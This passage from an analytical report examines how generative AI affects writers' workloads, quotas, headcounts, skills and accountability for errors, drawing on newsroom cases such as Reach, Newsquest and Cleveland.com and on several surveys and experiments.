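Maher reports that when Reach introduced Guten, it told staff that titles already using the tool had seen "an increase in page views and article volume". A journalist on a national title said it had been very useful in "our ever-shrinking teams at weekends". Reach has been vaguer about whether AI allows it to employ fewer people. When it announced the 2025 reorganisation, it listed a plan to "accelerate our tech and AI capabilities" alongside video and subscriptions, according to Scottish Financial Review's *NUJ fears ‘substantial job cuts’ as Reach accelerates AI*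 (2025). The National Union of Journalists (NUJ) asked for more detail on what part AI would play.

Earlier that year, when Reach merged its sports desks, the union's general secretary, Laura Davison, told Press Gazette that either fewer staff would have to do more work or Reach was seeking to fill the gap with AI. Both may be true, because if AI fills part of the gap, the remaining staff still have to check what it writes.

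Newsquest, another large publisher of British local papers, has created a separate job called "AI-assisted reporter". These reporters paste press releases, planning applications and community notices into a tool called Copy Creator, then correct the stories it drafts. Maher reports in *Newsquest now employing 36 'AI-assisted reporters'* that the company had seven of them at the end of 2023 and 36 by 2025. In *The AI-Assisted Reporter*, an award entry published by the Association of Online Publishers, Newsquest said a team of "30+" produced 9,000 stories a month.

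That comes to 250 to 300 stories a month per reporter. The reporters spend half a day a week in training, which would leave them 31 to 37 minutes per story in a 40-hour week. This is roughly three times as long as Gamurs planned to allow, but much less than most reported stories need. Newsquest says 9,000 is the actual output, and has not said whether each reporter has a target.

Newsquest says the arrangement frees its other journalists, more than 600 in all, to go out and find stories. In Maher's *How Newsquest and its seven AI-assisted reporters are using ChatGPT*, chief executive Henry Faure Walker gives an example from the *Hexham Courant*. When someone felled the Sycamore Gap tree nearby in September 2023, the paper's AI-assisted reporter could "pretty much hold the fort for the week" while a colleague covered the felling. Toby Granville, Newsquest's editorial development director,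 said the papers also have much more space to fill with stories because they now carry so few advertisements.

All of these claims come from executives or a prize entry. Granville said the AI-assisted reporters choose the work because they prefer it to traditional reporting, and that they can switch back. No AI-assisted reporter has described the workload in the published coverage, and Newsquest has not released an earlier headcount to compare with the 600.

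### Copywriters and agencies

Copywriters write advertising, company blogs and other commercial text, often for firms that the press never covers. Outsiders learn about AI in their work mainly from individuals, who rarely name the employer.

In 2024, a writer using the pseudonym "Benjamin Miller" told the BBC about the largest cut relative to team size. Miller led more than 60 writers and editors who produced articles promoting a company that packages and resells data, according to TechSpot. In early 2023 the employer brought in AI to cut costs. A manager entered a headline into an AI model, which generated an outline for the team to write from. Some months later the model began to write whole articles, and most of the team lost their jobs. By 2024 only Miller was left, according to Landymore's *Writer Alarmed When Company Fires His 60-Person Team*. A few months later the employer fired Miller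 too.

"All of a sudden I was just doing everyone's job," Miller told the BBC. Miller had to make the machine's prose sound more human, and the drafts needed more editing than human writers' copy had. If 60 people had each worked 40 hours a week, they would have worked 2,400 hours in total, far more than one person could. So either the employer published far fewer articles than before, or each one got much less human attention. Neither account gives the number of articles or includes a response from the employer.

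Noella Williams, a writer in Brooklyn, was a copywriter at a digital media agency that required staff to use ChatGPT for daily tasks. In *A Traumedy of Overwork and AI*, an interview in the newsletter Laid Off, she called the rule "just an excuse to give us more work to do". The agency laid her off in July 2025, citing "business reasons", and as far as she knew laid off nobody else that month.

Williams also describes an increase in workload after layoffs at an earlier employer, a lifestyle publication that laid off her boss and another editor, but she doesn't mention AI there. She says that when she pointed out that her workload had gone up and her pay had not, the publication put her on a performance improvement plan, a formal warning process that can end in dismissal. It laid her off in May 2024. She gives no figures for either job, and the interview includes no reply from either employer.

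The technology journalist Brian Merchant has gathered more accounts of this kind for *AI Killed My Job*, a newsletter series that had already covered translators, artists and tech workers. His December 2025 instalment on copywriters has stories from 12 of them, according to Willison's *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (2025). One had gone from offering other people jobs to "being relegated to someone who edits AI". Disassociated's *Copywriters who lost work to AI tell their stories* (2025) quotes another, who lost a job at a small marketing startup in spring 2023 along with most of the staff.

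Merchant was looking for people whose work AI had damaged, so his series can't show how many copywriters kept their jobs or what their employers now ask of them. But it does make Miller's experience look less unusual. Catrina Cowart, a US copywriter who has edited AI text, described the same sort of work to the BBC as tedious and very badly paid.

### Cleveland.com

Managers at Cleveland.com and the *Plain Dealer* describe a better outcome. Leila Atassi, the editor who supervises the AI rewrite desk, told CJR that reporters file as many stories as before and have gained a day a week. The desk uses an in-house version of ChatGPT.

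Around the same time, the newsroom's editor, Chris Quinn, told *The Washington Post* that reporters covering three suburban counties must now file four stories a day with the help of AI. Oremus and Nover (2026), in *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*, add that some of these stories are rewritten press releases, while others need proper reporting. If reporters also gain a fifth of an eight-hour day for meeting people, as Atassi's estimate implies, they have about 96 minutes left for each story.

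The two statements could both be true. Neither gives the number of stories these reporters filed before, and some of the suburban coverage is new, because the paper closed most of its outlying bureaus more than a decade ago. The newsroom's earlier AI tools had also already increased its output, so depending on what Atassi means by "before", the count may have stayed the same in 2026 at a level that AI had helped to raise.

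Running the desk also takes working time. *AI Rewrite Specialist*, the job advertisement, offered $65,000 to $70,000 a year. If the specialist works five days a week, the newsroom gains time only if the desk saves a day a week for each of more than five reporters. Neither manager has said how many reporters use it.

Outside critics mostly objected that reporters were not writing. The former newspaper reporter behind Convulsions' *AI Didn't Write This* thought AI had robbed reporters of "at least half the job". Staff who spoke anonymously to Oremus and Nover had complaints closer to workload and job security. One had tried to use AI and was surprised to read in an annual review that they had not used it enough. Another objected to Quinn's suggestion that AI could take over transcribing, proofreading and copyediting: "That 'busy work' used to be someone else's job."

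The Cleveland.com newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. Quinn has been bringing in AI tools for only about three years, so much of that decline must have other causes, but there is no published staff count from just before then. Quinn says AI is improving the paper's finances and helping it keep staff. In April 2026, after the site was criticised for AI-generated videos with a talking cartoon building, Quinn told a reporter that "we don't have resources to do it any other way", Mahadevan and Holan report in a newsletter from the journalism institute Poynter. That is a reasonable defence of using AI in a newsroom that has already lost most of its people, but those losses also mean that Cleveland.com can't show how AI affects a fully staffed newsroom.

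### The cases side by side

| Employer | Target before | Target after | Headcount before | Headcount after | AI tool | Evidence | Employer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamurs, 2023 | Unknown | 200–250 articles a week for one editor (advertised only) | About 170 | About 120 or fewer; another report says 40% cut | ChatGPT or similar | Job advertisement; press reports of the cuts | Withdrew the advertisement without explanation |
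| Clickout Media, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 20 fewer | Unknown | Unnamed staff; fake bylines on the sites | None |
| Reach, AI rewrites, 2024 | Unknown | 5 a day per team | 2,994 (2023) | 2,587 (2024) | Guten | Two unnamed journalists for the target; published staff figures | Did not answer questions about quotas |
| Reach, Birmingham, 2024 | Unknown | 8 a shift, then about 5 | Unknown | Unknown | None mentioned | Internal emails | Blamed lost traffic |
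| Newsquest, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown; actual output 250–300 a month each | 7 AI-assisted reporters; total unknown | 36 AI-assisted reporters; more than 600 journalists in all | Copy Creator | Executives; award entry | Says other reporters gain time |
| "Miller's" employer, 2023–24 | Unknown | Unknown | More than 60 | 1, then 0 | Unknown | One pseudonymous account | None reported |
| Williams's agency, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | ChatGPT | One named account | None reported |
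| Employers in Merchant's series | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 12 personal accounts | Unknown |
| Cleveland.com, 2026 | Unknown | 4 a day for suburban reporters | About 400 (late 1990s) | 71 | In-house version of ChatGPT | Named managers; unnamed staff | Says the aim is neither job cuts nor more output |

Some of these employers ask for a lot of AI-assisted copy, and some have far fewer staff than they used to. But nobody has published a pre-AI target for any of them, so these cases don't show AI causing a quota to rise from one known number to another.

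### How common is this?

Cases like these become public because the numbers are startling or because someone complains. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) gives a broader view, based on a survey of 280 editors, chief executives and digital leaders in 51 countries and territories. Of these, 67% said AI had not reduced jobs at their organisation, 16% reported a few job cuts among staff or freelancers, and 9% said AI had added jobs. Only 13% called the effect of AI in their newsrooms transformational, while 42% called it limited.

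At the start of 2026, most news leaders did not think AI had led to job cuts in their own newsrooms, and most of those who did said the cuts were small. This is good evidence that Miller's employer is not typical of publishing. It is weaker evidence about workloads, because a publisher can keep all its staff and still ask each of them for more stories.

Survey answers also depend on what leaders attribute to AI. Reach attributed its push for volume to lost traffic, and McClatchy's managers blamed layoffs on weak revenue. Executives at either company could sincerely say in a survey that AI had led to no job cuts. They might also prefer that answer because unions are asking the same question.

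The percentage of publishers that cut jobs can also differ from the percentage of journalists who work for them. Suppose nine publishers with 50 journalists each make no cuts, and a tenth with 2,500 makes some. Then 10% of the publishers have cut jobs, but that one publisher employs 85% of the journalists. The institute chose its respondents strategically rather than at random, so its results can't be scaled up to the whole industry. It also surveyed only news organisations, not the marketing firms and agencies where most of the copywriters' stories come from.

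The leaders' plans for the year suggest that many don't want more of the copy AI produces most cheaply. The share planning to do less general news exceeded the share planning to do more by 38 percentage points. For service journalism, such as practical advice, the gap was 42 points. They expected chatbots to supply that material directly to readers and wanted more original investigations and video instead.

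The cases in the table are all in English-language media in Britain or the United States, or at companies that publish for readers there. The institute's report also describes a case in Zimbabwe, where the Centre for Innovation and Technology, a news outlet, created an AI-generated presenter called Alice and has been able to make more videos with fewer staff. The report gives no figures for the videos or the staff. The outlet's founder, Zenzele Ndebele, also said that a virtual presenter leaves individual journalists less exposed in a country where they often face intimidation.

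Most British journalists use AI, but more often for tasks such as transcription than for drafting articles. In a separate Reuters Institute survey, 56% used it professionally at least once a week. The most common task was transcription or captioning, which 49% did with AI at least monthly, followed by translation (33%) and checking grammar or copy (30%). Only 16% used it at least monthly to generate parts of an article, such as headlines. Newsquest has created a job built around AI drafting, but the 36 people who do it make up at most about 6% of its journalists.

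## Do people who use generative AI end up working more?

Recorded hours have not gone up for most of the generative AI users researchers have followed. But many users say they fill the time they save with other tasks, so they can end up doing more work in the same hours. Few researchers have studied writers alone. Most of the evidence comes from larger groups that include writers, or from other heavy users of AI such as software developers.

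### How much time AI saves on writing

The best-known experiment on writing speed is Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from early 2023. Noy and Zhang recruited 453 university-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each wrote two short pieces of a kind they might produce at work, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first piece, half of them got access to ChatGPT. On the second, people without it took 27 minutes on average, and people with it took 11 minutes (40%) less. Graders who didn't know which group a text came from rated the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher in quality.

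Noy and Zhang assigned access to ChatGPT at random, so they can show that it caused the difference. They can't show how it affects a working week, because everyone had the same two pieces to write and got no more work if they finished early. In the workload formula, they measured t, the time per piece, and kept Q, the number of pieces, fixed.

Noy and Zhang's experiment also included very little checking time. A third of the participants given ChatGPT said they submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited the answer spent about three minutes doing so, with no effect on their grades. The tasks didn't require precise facts. A reporter who needed 11 minutes to check names and quotations would have lost all the time saved. Noy and Zhang expected fact-checking to reduce the benefit in real jobs. However, their participants used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old and was much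 less reliable than its successors.

Later estimates are mostly lower. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *AI and jobs* and put productivity gains at roughly 20–60% in controlled experiments but 15–30% in real workplaces. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. Coupé and Wu (2025) combined results from many kinds of work in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* and found an average gain of 17%. If the whole gain came from working faster, the same work would take about 15% less time, which would save a writer who spends 30 hours a week on articles a little over four hours.

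Getting good work out of AI can also take more effort than the early experiment implied. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people wrote short professional briefs with AI. Some used a version that made them set out their goals and break the task into steps before it produced a draft. They wrote better briefs but found the work more mentally demanding and rated the AI as less helpful. Everyone had AI, so the experiment doesn't measure time saved. The results suggest that a writer on a tight quota has a reason to skip the planning that would improve the brief.

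### Did working hours change?

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found evidence of longer hours in an American government survey in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. They ranked occupations by how far ChatGPT could help with their tasks, then compared time diaries from 2022 with those from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The working week grew by 3.75 hours more in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up, and leisure shrank by almost the same amount.

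That is a very large change for a single year, and the diaries don't show who used AI. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which only a third of organisations had adopted generative AI in 2023. Suppose, generously, that the share of workers using it was 50 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation. Each user would have to work 7.5 extra hours a week to produce the gap, unless AI also lengthened the week for non-users. The researchers allowed for changes across whole industries and states, but something else may have changed for these occupations in 2023.

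Their main sample probably also contains few journalists, because it excludes the technology sector, which they define to include the entire information industry. In the Census classification, that industry includes newspaper and magazine publishers.

Jiang and colleagues asked whether people were working longer because they had taken over the tasks of coworkers who had lost their jobs. They thought this unlikely, since they found little relation between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment. But that comparison covers whole occupations, so one employer's cuts would not show up if another was hiring.

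They also found that hours rose more where a few employers dominated hiring for an occupation in a region, which leaves workers with less bargaining power. This may explain why AI could lengthen the working week when earlier technology shortened it. In the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*, the economist Alexander Bick says that since the industrial revolution "we have become richer and are working less." Workers could afford shorter hours because their wages rose with productivity. If employers or their customers get most of the benefit from AI, workers won't get the raises that would let them work less.

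In Denmark, by contrast, the recorded hours of AI chatbot users and comparable non-users followed the same trend in the two years after ChatGPT's release. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including journalists and marketing professionals, about their chatbot use in late 2024. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of hours and pay. Their estimates rule out an average difference in hours of more than 2%, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week.

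Nobody assigned chatbots to these workers at random, so the evidence of causation is weaker than in an experiment. But Humlum and Vestergaard knew who used the tools and could adjust for differences between the groups that existed before ChatGPT. They also show that comparing occupations by their exposure to AI can mislead. In Denmark, as in the United States, employment of young workers has declined in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the Danish decline. Similarly, something other than chatbot use could explain part of the increase in the American diaries.

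The Danish study is the better guide to whether using AI lengthens the official working week, but it is less informative about unpaid work. Its data on hours come from a register that the tax authorities compile, which probably misses a draft that someone finishes at home in the evening, while a diary would record it. The data also stop in December 2024, and people now give AI much longer tasks than they did then. And because the workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't cut staff any faster than others, the results can't show what happens to a writer whose team has been halved.

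Microsoft studied a narrower question in a randomised trial of Copilot, the AI assistant it sells with its office software. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom got access for six months. Workers with access spent 1.3 hours less on email each week than those without. Those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours out of nearly 12. Time spent on email outside normal hours fell by about 18 minutes a week on average, and by 50 minutes for these regular users. Workers with access did not complete significantly more documents.

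This is good evidence that an AI tool can cut work after hours. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, but they took their measurements from software logs rather than workers' impressions. They tracked time only in particular programs, not across the whole working week. The firms also had little opportunity to demand more work, because it is hard to raise a whole team's quota when one person gets through email faster. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, and typically about one in eight of a worker's close colleagues had one.

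### Who keeps the time?

South Korean workers seem to have kept much of the time they saved with AI for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in mid-2025. Among people who had used AI at work in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, though about half reported almost no change. Those who saved more time did not produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that users mostly took the saved time as leisure during the working day, and suggest that they could do this because their output quotas had often stayed the same.

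In Denmark, by contrast, 85% of chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they put saved time into other job tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. The survey questions may explain part of the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard asked people what they did with the time, and some people don't like to admit to longer breaks. Suh and Oh worked out the answer from separate questions about hours and output, so their respondents had to make a difficult estimate of how much they would have produced without AI. More than a third of these respondents said their output had fallen since they began to use it.

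Both surveys rely on workers' own accounts, and neither can establish that AI caused the change. The Korean figure is still useful for checking staffing plans. A saving of 3.8% is about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. In a team of 26, that is roughly one person's share of the work, so if one member leaves, the others return to their old hours. At the *Idaho Statesman*, which by one count lost 10 of its 18 reporters, the same saving would have covered less than one reporter's work. Writers may save more time than the average Korean worker, but they would need to save far more to make up for cuts that large.

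### More work in the same day

In the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) give the closest description of how people fill the time. They studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months in 2025. Ye regularly watched people work on site, sat in on meetings, and did more than 40 interviews. The company gave staff broad access to AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

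Ye described three changes in an interview with Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school. People took on tasks that a colleague used to do or that nobody would have attempted before. They also sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they were working during what had been breaks. And they worked on several tasks at once, for example by running an AI system in the background while they reviewed code or attended a meeting.

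Employees did much of this "without being asked", and many enjoyed it. Ye noticed that people talked about momentum when describing a particular moment with the tools. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some of the same people felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. The programmer Willison (2026) recognised the pattern in a blog post about the article. Willison could get a lot done with two or three AI-assisted projects running in parallel, but had almost no mental energy left for the day after an hour or two.

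Ranganathan and Ye studied one company in an industry with unusual enthusiasm for AI, and they had no similar company without AI to compare it with. Observation and interviews are a good way to learn how extra work builds up, but they can't establish how many hours AI added or how many employees would have been just as busy without it. These habits might also differ in a newsroom. A programmer can leave an agent to test code over lunch, while a reporter who leaves one to draft a story still has to read every line before publication.

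A larger survey, *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026), points the other way on workload. It covered 415 software developers recruited through open-source projects. Of those who used AI often or always, 68.6% said their workload was manageable, compared with 55.3% of those who used it less or not at all. If AI usually overloaded people, one would expect frequent users to be less likely to say this.

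The survey can't show that AI made the workload manageable, since developers who aren't overwhelmed may have more time to learn new tools. Frequent users didn't seem less tired either, with about 65% reporting that they felt mentally and physically exhausted, compared with 63% of the others. Frequent users also reported a heavier load of code review, the programming equivalent of checking time. One developer said AI could get a task 70% of the way in a few minutes, but that reviewing made the remaining 30% take nearly as long as the whole job used to.

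Danish workers report this kind of work too. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users said the tools had created new workloads for them. When Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' descriptions of their new tasks, about 35% of the new AI-related work was reviewing the quality of AI output or making sure that its use was ethical and followed the rules. Marketing professionals mentioned "prompting and iterating with AI to produce marketing copy", which probably replaces some older writing work as well as adding to it. Even 4% of people who had never used a chatbot said AI had given them more to do.

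### Rising expectations

Ye told Counts that extra effort can gradually become the standard. This is the ratchet effect again, except that here it starts with enthusiasm.

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,362 public-sector workers in the United Kingdom, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Among those who had used generative AI, 79% said it had made them more productive and 29% said it had increased what was expected of them at work. Two-thirds said it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work.

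More than half of South African users said expectations had risen, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other regions. Based on the published rates of use, South Africans made up about 31% of the users in the sample, and they were most of those who reported higher expectations. Without them, the overall figure would fall from 29% to below 20%. The researchers did not weight the sample to match each country's workforce, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many people they recruited in each place.

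Formal adoption of AI was also most common in South Africa, where just over half of respondents said their organisation had adopted it, against 36% in the UK, 32% in the United States and 19% in the EU. Expectations may plausibly rise once a manager has paid for the tool and knows who is using it, but four regions are too few to test that idea. The South African respondents were also younger and more likely to work in technology, where staff reported higher expectations more often than those in other professions.

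Respondents answered the survey once, in March 2025, so their answers show how they saw the change but can't prove that AI caused it. It is also unclear whether "expected" meant a formal target, a hint from a supervisor, or a general feeling that everyone else was now faster. One developer in Afroz and colleagues' survey described "a growing expectation to deliver more simply because these tools are available", and added that some non-technical colleagues thought AI could solve everything.

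### Extra work by choice or by order

Most of the research provides no way to distinguish a writer who takes on a sixth story because AI makes it easy from one whose editor has raised the quota from five to six. The difference matters because the first writer can, at least in principle, go back to five.

| Study | Who | What it measured | Can it show cause? | Extra work by choice or by order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
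| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | Time and quality on one short task | Yes, for that task | Neither; the task was fixed |
| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 office workers | Time in email, meetings and documents | Yes | Little sign of extra work |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers | Recorded hours; reported tasks | Partly, for hours | Not separated |
| Jiang and colleagues | American diary-keepers | Hours worked | Weakly; actual AI use unknown | Not separated |
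| Suh and Oh | 5,512 Korean workers | Reported time and output | No | Little sign of extra work |
| Ranganathan and Ye | One company of about 200 | Observed and described work | No | Mostly by choice |
| Esnaashari and colleagues | 3,362 public-sector workers | Reported productivity and expectations | No | Higher expectations, source unknown |
| Afroz and colleagues | 415 developers | Reported workload and exhaustion | No | Not separated |

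The technology company is the clearest case of people choosing to do more work, but even there the work may not stay voluntary. Someone who starts doing a colleague's editing out of curiosity can find a year later that the colleague has gone and the editing is now part of the job. Ye describes how rising expectations could lead to this, but she presents it as a risk and doesn't report how many people it happened to.

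Employers seem to influence how much new work AI creates. In Denmark, about 8% of users took on entirely new tasks because of AI where the employer had no AI policy, tool or training, compared with about 17% where the employer actively promoted it. Employers may have told some of those workers to take on the new tasks, while others may have found more uses for AI after being taught to use it.

None of these researchers recorded workers' output quotas before and after AI arrived, so their results can't confirm or rule out what journalists at Reach described, a target managers set with the new tool in mind. They mostly observed people whose employers had changed little else. The Danish workplaces kept their staff, Microsoft's participants were often almost the only ones with the tool, and many Korean workers apparently had the same amount to produce as before. Under those conditions, AI did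 not lengthen the recorded workweek, and some people had easier workdays.

Suh and Oh don't expect Korean workers to keep the time they now save permanently. They call that time "latent productivity" and write that turning it into output will probably take performance incentives and redesigned jobs. For a writer, a higher quota would turn the saved time into output.

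## How does AI change the skill, satisfaction and responsibility in a writing job?

When software produces the first draft, a writer may work the same hours but spend less of them composing sentences and more giving instructions and checking and correcting the output.

Law and Varanasi (2025), in *Generative AI & Changing Work*, call these new tasks "AI managerial labor". They reviewed 23 studies of people in 18 occupations, mostly in technology and design but including fiction writing and fact-checking. People had to give the tool background on a job, set the length and style of its output, verify details and fix mistakes. Many had handed over chores such as summarising and transcription, and some were glad to. Others felt demoted. A graphic artist who now passed ideas to an image generator and repaired the results called the change "heartbreaking". One designer gave the material for a new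 project to GPT-4 instead of spending a day or a week reading up on it. That saves time, but the designer then knows less about the subject when checking the output.

How people feel about a text they write with AI depends partly on how much of it the AI wrote. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Dhillon and colleagues, in which single-sentence suggestions from AI did not improve people's writing. Whole-paragraph suggestions made the writing better and faster, but people felt less ownership and less satisfaction. In another experiment, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on AI for an essay found their work less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI. The two groups were about equally satisfied, though, so the experiments disagree about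 satisfaction. Neither experiment can show how people would feel after a year of such work.

### A survey of 403 professional writers

Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed writers about their jobs for *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*. They recruited about 450 people in North America through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 403 after removing unsuitable or careless responses. All worked full-time in writing-focused jobs, most often in marketing or publishing. The researchers sought out people with positive views of AI as well as people with negative ones.

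Respondents rated statements from 1 to 7. Six measured how much they saw AI as a rival, such as "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work." Three measured how much they saw it as a collaborator, such as "To achieve positive results in work, I must collaborate with Generative AI." The largest of the four groups of writers the researchers identified, with 146 people, scored high on both scales.

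Five statements about efficiency and time management measured productivity, and three other statements measured job satisfaction. For skill maintenance, respondents reported whether they now put more or less effort into developing each of 21 skills than before they used AI, but nobody tested how well they wrote.

| Outcome | Link with seeing AI as a collaborator | Link with seeing AI as a rival | Share of variation explained |
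|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.31 | 0.05 (not significant) | 11% |
| Job satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.01 (not significant) | 5% |
| Skill maintenance, overall | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.23 | 6.5% |

The links are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread. Among writers of the same age, sex and education who see AI as a rival to the same degree, those who score one standard deviation higher on collaboration score about 0.31 standard deviations higher on productivity on average, or a little over a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. These differences are modest. The last column shows how much of the variation in each outcome the two attitudes, age, sex and education explain together, which is about 5% for satisfaction.

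Varanasi and colleagues conclude that seeing AI as a collaborator is associated with higher productivity and satisfaction, but also with long-term skill deterioration. Their figures don't really support the claim about skills. Writers who saw AI as a collaborator did not report less effort on maintaining their skills overall, and they reported slightly more for cognitive skills. Seeing AI as a rival went with a larger increase in effort. The four groups showed no reliable difference in effort on writing skills specifically. Writers who strongly saw AI as both a collaborator and a rival reported the most skill maintenance overall, but those who saw it as a collaborator and not much of a rival were the most productive.

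Respondents described losses more clearly in their written answers. A healthcare copywriter doing contract work for an agency that required AI said it took some of the "spark" out of the process and left less room for ideas than five years earlier. A business writer in digital marketing had spent less time learning new skills because AI could do the work. An editor in advertising, whose writers now drafted with AI, was "almost putting in more effort than before" to make the copy sound human. Some respondents were learning to hide signs that AI had written something.

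Others thought they had gained. A copywriter in the technology industry was putting more effort into storytelling and brand voice, which AI couldn't fully replicate. A technical writer in the space industry let software handle proofreading, style and even fact-checking to concentrate on "higher-value work". Respondents also said employers and clients now expected more output because they assumed AI made writers faster.

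### Why the survey cannot show cause

Seeing AI as a collaborator may make writers more productive, but being productive may also lead them to see AI as a collaborator, as with the software developers in Afroz and colleagues' survey. The employer could also affect both a writer's productivity and their attitude to AI. For example, an employer who trains people to use new software may also manage them better in other ways. In the group that scored high on both scales, 59% said their workplace encouraged AI. Among those who saw it as a rival and not as a collaborator, 23% said their workplace discouraged it. The researchers found that role and industry made little difference to their results, but they don't report adjusting for workplace policy.

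Everyone also answered all the questions in one sitting of about 15 minutes, so someone in a good mood may have rated the software, the job and their own efficiency highly.

The survey also missed writers who had lost their jobs. "Benjamin Miller", the copywriter whose employer replaced a team of more than 60 and then fired Miller too, would have qualified only with another full-time writing job. If AI drives out the people who like it least, those who remain will look more satisfied even if nobody's satisfaction has risen. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would need to follow the same writers from before AI arrived, including those who leave, or choose at random which writers get AI.

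### Ghostwriter or sounding board

Chen and Chan's *Large Language Model in Creative Work* (2024) reports an experiment on how different uses of AI affect writing quality. Experts and non-experts wrote advertisements without AI, with AI as a "ghostwriter" that produced the draft, or with AI as a "sounding board" that gave feedback on their own draft. The researchers then ran the advertisements on major social media platforms and counted clicks.

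Experts who used the ghostwriter did worse than experts who had no AI, according to *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), which reviews the experiment. Chen and Chan attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a given starting point. An expert who might have had a better idea edits the AI's idea instead. The ghostwriter did not significantly help non-experts either. The sounding board helped them, and their advertisements then drew about as many clicks as the experts' did.

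Noy and Zhang, by contrast, found that ChatGPT improved professionals' writing. But their graders marked pieces such as press releases and emails, where competent standard text may be enough, while an advertisement has to stand out. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that novices' gains in such experiments may come from "passive pasting", handing in the machine's text without learning anything. Chen and Chan's results are also a few years old. Anchoring does less harm when the starting point is good, so a current model might not hold experts back as much.

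For skilled writers, the experiment supports writing first and asking AI for feedback afterwards, but a quota encourages them to let AI write the draft. In the earlier invented example, AI cut the drafting time from 2.5 hours to half an hour. A writer who uses AI only for feedback still needs the full 2.5 hours, plus time to read the comments, so the feedback may improve each piece but can't help the writer produce twice as many pieces.

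### Who answers for errors?

Reporters at the *Sacramento Bee* were responsible for checking stories produced by McClatchy's content scaling agent (CSA), although the *Bee* had agreed to leave their names off those stories. In April 2026, the *Bee* used the CSA to produce a version of a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, then a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the original story's reporters reviewed the new version, as company policy required, but missed the mistake. McClatchy told the *Bee*'s union that the CSA "does not add, change, or invent facts".

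The paper removed the line but published no correction, apparently against McClatchy's policy. Greg Farmer, the executive in charge of local news, said its journalists had reviewed the article and "confirmed it was factual". He said an editor had made the change because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

An earlier error did more measurable damage. In June 2025, the *Idaho Statesman* published an AI-compiled list of closing businesses that wrongly included Clairvoyant Brewing, a Boise brewery. The brewery had announced in January that it would close and in February that it would stay open, and the paper's reporters had covered both announcements correctly. The brewery's co-owner told The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, that sales had since fallen by 20 to 50%, depending on the month. The list may not account for the whole drop, since the brewery had planned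 to close. Michael Lycklama, the union's chair, said in Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho Statesman newsroom strikes against 'unfair wages,' 'AI slop'* (2026) that McClatchy deleted the story without a correction.

The list came from a separate tool that summarises several published articles at once. Editors usually review these lists, but the reporters whose work goes into them rarely see them before publication. Union members checked dozens of the lists and found errors in many.

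*The New York Times* more directly blamed a reporter, its Canada bureau chief, saying in an editor's note that the reporter should have verified an AI tool's output. The reporter's story about Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had included a quotation from the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, that was actually the tool's summary of his views. The tool had presented the summary as a quotation. The *Times* had no further comment, and Columbia Journalism Review mentions no disciplinary action.

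### Writers who lost work over AI errors

In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted a story containing invented quotations attributed to an engineer, Scott Shambaugh. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site then dismissed Benj Edwards, a senior reporter who covered AI. Edwards was working from bed with a fever and very little sleep. He tried to extract exact quotations with an experimental AI tool, and when it failed he asked ChatGPT why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words and mistook it for his exact words. Edwards told readers that he "should have taken a sick day" and that his co-author had no part in the error.

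404 Media adds that Edwards was rushing to finish. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the episode a "serious failure of our standards" and said the quotations broke its written policy. Nobody has reported a story quota for Edwards, and he did not say anyone refused him time off.

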